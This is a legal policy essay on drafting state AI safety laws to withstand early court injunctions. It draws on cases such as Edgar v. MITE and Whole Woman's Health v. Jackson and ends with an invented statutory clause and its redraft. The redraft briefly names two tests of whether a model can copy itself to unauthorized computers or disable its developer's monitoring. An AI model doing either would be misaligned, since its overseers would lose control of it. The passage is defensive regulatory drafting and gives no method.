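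California's SB 976 offers some evidence that delaying a provision's start date can make it harder to block early. The law's age checks start two years after its other duties, and the Ninth Circuit found NetChoice's facial challenge to them premature, partly because of the delay. Another reason was that companies might be able to check ages in the background without asking users for anything.

Delaying a law postpones its protections and gives companies time to lobby for repeal. Colorado twice postponed or replaced its first AI law before it took effect. Businesses may also want the duties phased in in a different order. Crenshaw proposed staged dates for Colorado's current law that would begin with the highest-impact obligations, starting with human review of automated decisions. That order would bring the main benefits sooner, but the most contested duties would also reach a judge first.

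A law can also stall because its rules are unfinished. A company can say it does not know what the law requires, and the attorney general can reasonably answer that a lawsuit should wait. Colorado's freeze followed this reasoning. Two months before the state's new law was due to take effect, its rules were in draft, and EPIC was still objecting that many of them would let businesses avoid responsibility.

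A statute can require final rules at least six months before its effective date, but agencies miss deadlines, so it should also specify what happens if they do. The safest choice is to write the duties in enough detail that they apply without rules. The California appeals court that ended the delay to the state's privacy rules found that the text did not promise a one-year gap, which suggests that judges will follow clear language about dates. However, a detailed law takes longer to write, and a legislature can't correct technical mistakes as easily as an agency can.

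### Weigh grace periods against deterrence

A cure period gives a company time to fix a violation before the state can punish it. Together with a modest first penalty, it should make the threatened harm look less severe and less immediate. It also counters the argument from *Ex parte Young* that nobody can risk breaking the law to test it.

Low penalties and cure periods help little in speech cases, because the harm is the lost speech rather than the fine. Nebraska's maximum penalty was $2,500 per violation, and the judge still found irreparable harm. California's Design Code had a 90-day cure period, but the state did not seriously contest irreparable harm in either appeal, so the appeals judges never considered whether the period made a difference. These provisions may help more in the Eighth Circuit, which now requires stronger proof of harm, or against claims unrelated to speech.

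A cure period can help a challenger that sues late, because a judge may count the time left until enforcement rather than until the effective date, as one did in NetChoice's Virginia case.

A period for fixing violations without penalty weakens deterrence most if it covers every violation. Suppose a developer would save $3 million by skipping a required test, and the state has a 50% chance of finding out. If the penalty for a first violation is $1 million, the expected penalty is $500,000. If the developer can avoid the penalty by running the test after the state complains, the expected penalty is close to zero.

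Colorado's new law limits the problem by making its 60-day cure period conditional (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026). An AI statute could allow companies to correct incomplete paperwork but not a skipped test or a knowingly false report. Penalties could start low and rise each week a violation continued. A company that wanted to test the law in good faith would still face a limited first penalty.

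### Speed up the case where the state can

Some legislatures might want to require that facial suits be filed within, say, 60 days of signing. Such a deadline might work for state constitutional claims in state court, but it probably would not work for federal constitutional claims. Companies usually bring federal claims under a civil rights law from 1871, and federal courts apply the state's general time limit for personal injury suits to them, which is typically measured in years. In *Felder v. Casey* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to let Wisconsin require people to give notice of such claims within 120 days.

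Congress has more power over federal courts than state legislatures do. The law on TikTok's ownership gave challengers 165 days to sue and sent their cases directly to one appeals court. A federal AI safety statute could do the same.

A state can control its own timing in a lawsuit, though it cannot make a federal judge rule by a certain date. It can leave at least six months between signing and the effective date, and have its attorney general publish guidance early so that challengers have less reason to wait. It can also require the attorney general to decide within 14 days whether to appeal an injunction and to ask for a quick hearing. This requirement has few drawbacks, although a rushed appeal may be a mistake if the state needs more evidence.

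### Give the legislature a voice, and limit freezes

An attorney general may dislike a law they must defend. North Carolina had this problem after its Republican legislature passed a voter identification law over a Democratic governor's veto. The attorney general, also a Democrat, was responsible for defending the law in court. State law also authorized the legislature's leaders to speak for the state, and they asked to join the case.

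In *Berger v. North Carolina State Conference of the NAACP* (2022), eight U.S. Supreme Court justices ruled that North Carolina's legislative leaders could join the defense of a state law. The lower courts had refused to let them because they presumed that the attorney general's defense was adequate. The Supreme Court held that a state can choose more than one official to represent its interests, and that a federal court should normally respect that choice.

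Legislative leaders can defend a law in court on the state's behalf only if state law already authorizes them to. In *Virginia House of Delegates v. Bethune-Hill* (2019), one chamber of Virginia's legislature could not appeal on the state's behalf because the state had given that job to its attorney general. A drafter can prevent this with a sentence naming the leaders who may join a suit.

That sentence would not have let Colorado's legislature veto the agreement with xAI, because under a 1986 Supreme Court decision, a party that joins a case can object to a settlement but cannot block it just by refusing to sign. Involving legislators also carries political risks. If a leader tells the press that a law will clean up offensive speech, the challenger can use that statement as evidence, and two state lawyers may defend the same clause differently in court.

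A statute could regulate agreed freezes directly. It could allow the attorney general to sign one only if the agreement

- appears on a public website at least 14 days before it takes effect, unless a court deadline makes that impossible;
- goes to the legislature's leaders and explains why a freeze is better than a hearing;
- names the companies and provisions that it covers;
- ends after 120 days unless the attorney general publishes a reason to renew it.

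These rules would have settled how long Colorado's freeze lasted and whom it protected. But under them, a challenger may refuse a short or narrow freeze and ask for an injunction instead, which might force an attorney general into a hearing the state would lose.

No court is known to have ruled on limits of this kind, and they may conflict with an attorney general's powers under a state constitution. In 2018 Wisconsin's legislature gave one of its committees a veto over many of the attorney general's settlements. In 2025 the state supreme court held the veto unconstitutional for suits the attorney general brings to enforce state law. A duty to notify the public and the legislature is less intrusive than a veto and more likely to survive a court challenge.

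### Settle what happens if a block was wrong

Suppose a judge blocks a reporting law for 15 months, and an appeals court then upholds it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Edgar v. MITE Corp* (1982) shows why it is uncertain whether the state can fine companies for the reports they did not file during those months.

MITE wanted to take over an Illinois company, Chicago Rivet & Machine. Illinois law required it to register the offer first, but on February 2, 1979, a federal judge barred the state from enforcing that law. Three days later, MITE published its offer without registering. Illinois said it would seek penalties if the courts upheld the law. The Supreme Court struck the law down, so it never had to decide whether the injunction permanently protected MITE from penalties.

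Justice John Paul Stevens thought that an injunction against enforcing a state law did not protect people from later penalties for violating the law while the injunction was in force. He reasoned that an injunction restrains an official for a time, and that a federal judge has no power to excuse anyone from obeying a valid state law. A state court might still choose to accept the injunction as a defense.

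Justice Thurgood Marshall replied that temporary protection is little better than none, because few people will act if the state can punish them later. He would have presumed that the protection was permanent unless the judge's order said otherwise. He also thought it relevant that Illinois had never asked a court to suspend the injunction.

A legislature could claim the right to collect penalties for the whole period, including the time when a court had blocked the law. Jonathan Mitchell, who reportedly wrote the Texas abortion law of 2021, argued that officials can use the threat of later penalties to get people to comply even while a law is blocked. A related clause in the Texas law stops people from relying on a court decision that a later court overrules.

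*The Enduring Protection of Prospective Relief* (Yeomans, 2023) argues that Mitchell's idea, that an injunction does not protect people from later punishment, would defeat the purpose of early review. People can sue before enforcement because fear of punishment keeps them from using their rights. If that fear continued after they won an injunction, the court would have given them no remedy. In 2022, Texas's attorney general used Mitchell's idea to oppose an election official's request for an injunction, claiming that it could not help her because she could still be punished later. The judge issued the injunction anyway, and an appeals court set it aside on other grounds.

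Yeomans has the stronger argument when a law affects speech. A safety statute could take a milder approach, although it is untested. The law could waive penalties for the period when it was blocked, but require companies to file overdue reports or test models still in use within 30 days after the block ends. The state would lose some fines but still get most of the information, though too late to avert any harm that timely reports might have prevented.

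### Private suits can avoid early review, at a price

If only private citizens can enforce a law, a company may have no official to sue in advance.

Texas used this design in 2021 for a law banning most abortions after about six weeks of pregnancy. State officials could not enforce it, but almost anyone else could sue a person who performed or assisted a banned abortion and collect at least $10,000. The law conflicted with the Supreme Court's abortion precedents at the time.

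Clinics tried suing several kinds of defendant. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Whole Woman's Health v. Jackson* (2021), the majority ruled out most of them:

- State judges and court clerks were not the clinics' opponents, because they decide or file cases and do not enforce the law.
- The attorney general had no power to enforce the law, and an order against him could not bind every private person in any case.
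- One abortion opponent had sworn that he did not intend to sue the clinics.

Eight justices did allow the suit to continue against officials who license doctors, nurses and pharmacists. The Texas Supreme Court then held that those officials could not enforce the law either, which ended the challenge.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, answered that anyone sued under the law could raise the Constitution as a defense, and that people often assert their rights that way. But a clinic had to risk repeated suits before it could raise that defense. Abortions in Texas fell by about half after the law took effect, according to a study that Yeomans cites. According to the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, Chief Justice John Roberts objected that the law's purpose and effect was to "nullify" the Court's rulings. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned that other states would copy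 the law. California did so the next year in a law on certain guns.

The design also works for technology laws. Utah lets private people sue pornography sites that do not check visitors' ages. The sites' trade group sued the attorney general and the public safety commissioner, but a judge dismissed the case in 2023 and the law stayed in effect (Metz, *Utah law requiring age verification for porn sites remains in effect*). The Tenth Circuit (2024) upheld the dismissal. According to the Free Speech Coalition's *10th Circuit Reaffirms Motion to Dismiss in Utah Age-Verification Case*, two of the three judges rejected the trade group's argument that the officials were involved through the state's digital identity card. They did not decide whether the age check was constitutional.

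Utah also shifted enforcement of its rules on social media addiction to private lawsuits. The *H.Z. v. Hass Amended Complaint* (2024), from FIRE, a free speech group representing the challengers, alleges that the state did this to escape early court review.

Leaving enforcement entirely to private lawsuits is the most effective way to keep a law in force, and the hardest to justify. It works equally well for an unconstitutional law, and it puts the most pressure on people who cannot afford to be sued. It also suits AI safety poorly. A missing risk report rarely injures an identifiable person, so the law would have to pay strangers to sue, and courts could disagree about the same safety plan. A state can instead let injured people claim damages and have its attorney general enforce the main duties, although companies could then challenge those duties early.

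### One clause, before and after

The following clause is invented, as is its redraft. The first version has several of the faults that have cost states their laws:

> A developer of advanced AI shall publish a report on the harm its systems could cause to society, explain why it considers those risks acceptable, and take reasonable steps to prevent dangerous outputs. The attorney general shall adopt rules defining "dangerous." Each violation carries a penalty of $10 million. This act takes effect on January 1, 2028.

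A version that is easier to defend would be longer:

> **(a) Definitions.** A "covered model" is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and developed, deployed or operated at least partly in this state. A "large developer" is a covered model's developer whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The two "control tests" measure whether a model can copy itself to a computer it has no authorization to use, and whether it can turn off its developer's monitoring. **(b) Testing.** A large developer shall run both control tests before releasing a covered model. **(c) Filing.** Within 15 days after releasing a covered model, a large developer shall file with the Office of Technology the date, method and result of each control test it has run on that model. **(d) Publication.** The office may publish the date and result of a test. It shall keep the method confidential.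 **(e) Penalties.** The attorney general may seek up to $250,000 for a first violation and $1 million for a later one. A developer has 30 days to complete an incomplete filing. This period does not apply to a skipped test or a knowingly false filing. **(f) Severability.** Each duty is independent. If a court blocks subsection (b), subsection (c) still applies to tests that a developer chooses to run. If a court blocks publication, the duty to file remains. **(g) Blocked periods.** No penalty applies to a duty while a court order blocks its enforcement. Within 30 days after the order ends, a developer shall complete any overdue filing, and any overdue test of a model still in use. **(h) Starting dates.** Subsection (c) applies to models released on or after January 1, 2028, and subsection (b) to models released on or after January 1, 2029. Neither subsection depends on the adoption of rules.

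The changes serve these purposes:

- Two physical tests replace "harm to society" and "dangerous outputs," so the state does not judge what a model says.
- The developer reports results and no longer has to explain why it finds a risk acceptable.
- The coverage rule requires a link to the state. In *Edgar*, the Illinois law could have stopped a takeover even if none of the target's shareholders lived in Illinois, and the justices struck it down for burdening interstate trade.
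- The office publishes the result itself, and the method stays confidential because it may contain trade secrets or help an attacker.
- Testing and filing both rely on the definitions but not on each other, which lets either one survive alone.
- The lower penalties weaken a claim that the law frightens companies out of court, while the limits on the cure period preserve some deterrence.
- Filing starts a year before testing, since it is the safer duty and may produce evidence to support the other one.

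The coverage rule and the severability clause use the best-tested techniques. The filing duty has some support in Judge Smith's remarks about risk reports. The case for the mandatory tests and the rule for blocked periods is conjecture.

The redraft also covers much less than the original. A model could pass both tests and still help someone make a biological weapon. A test for that ability is more vulnerable to a free speech claim, so the drafter could put it in a separate section with its own evidence, definition and starting date. A court could then block that section without stopping the other tests.
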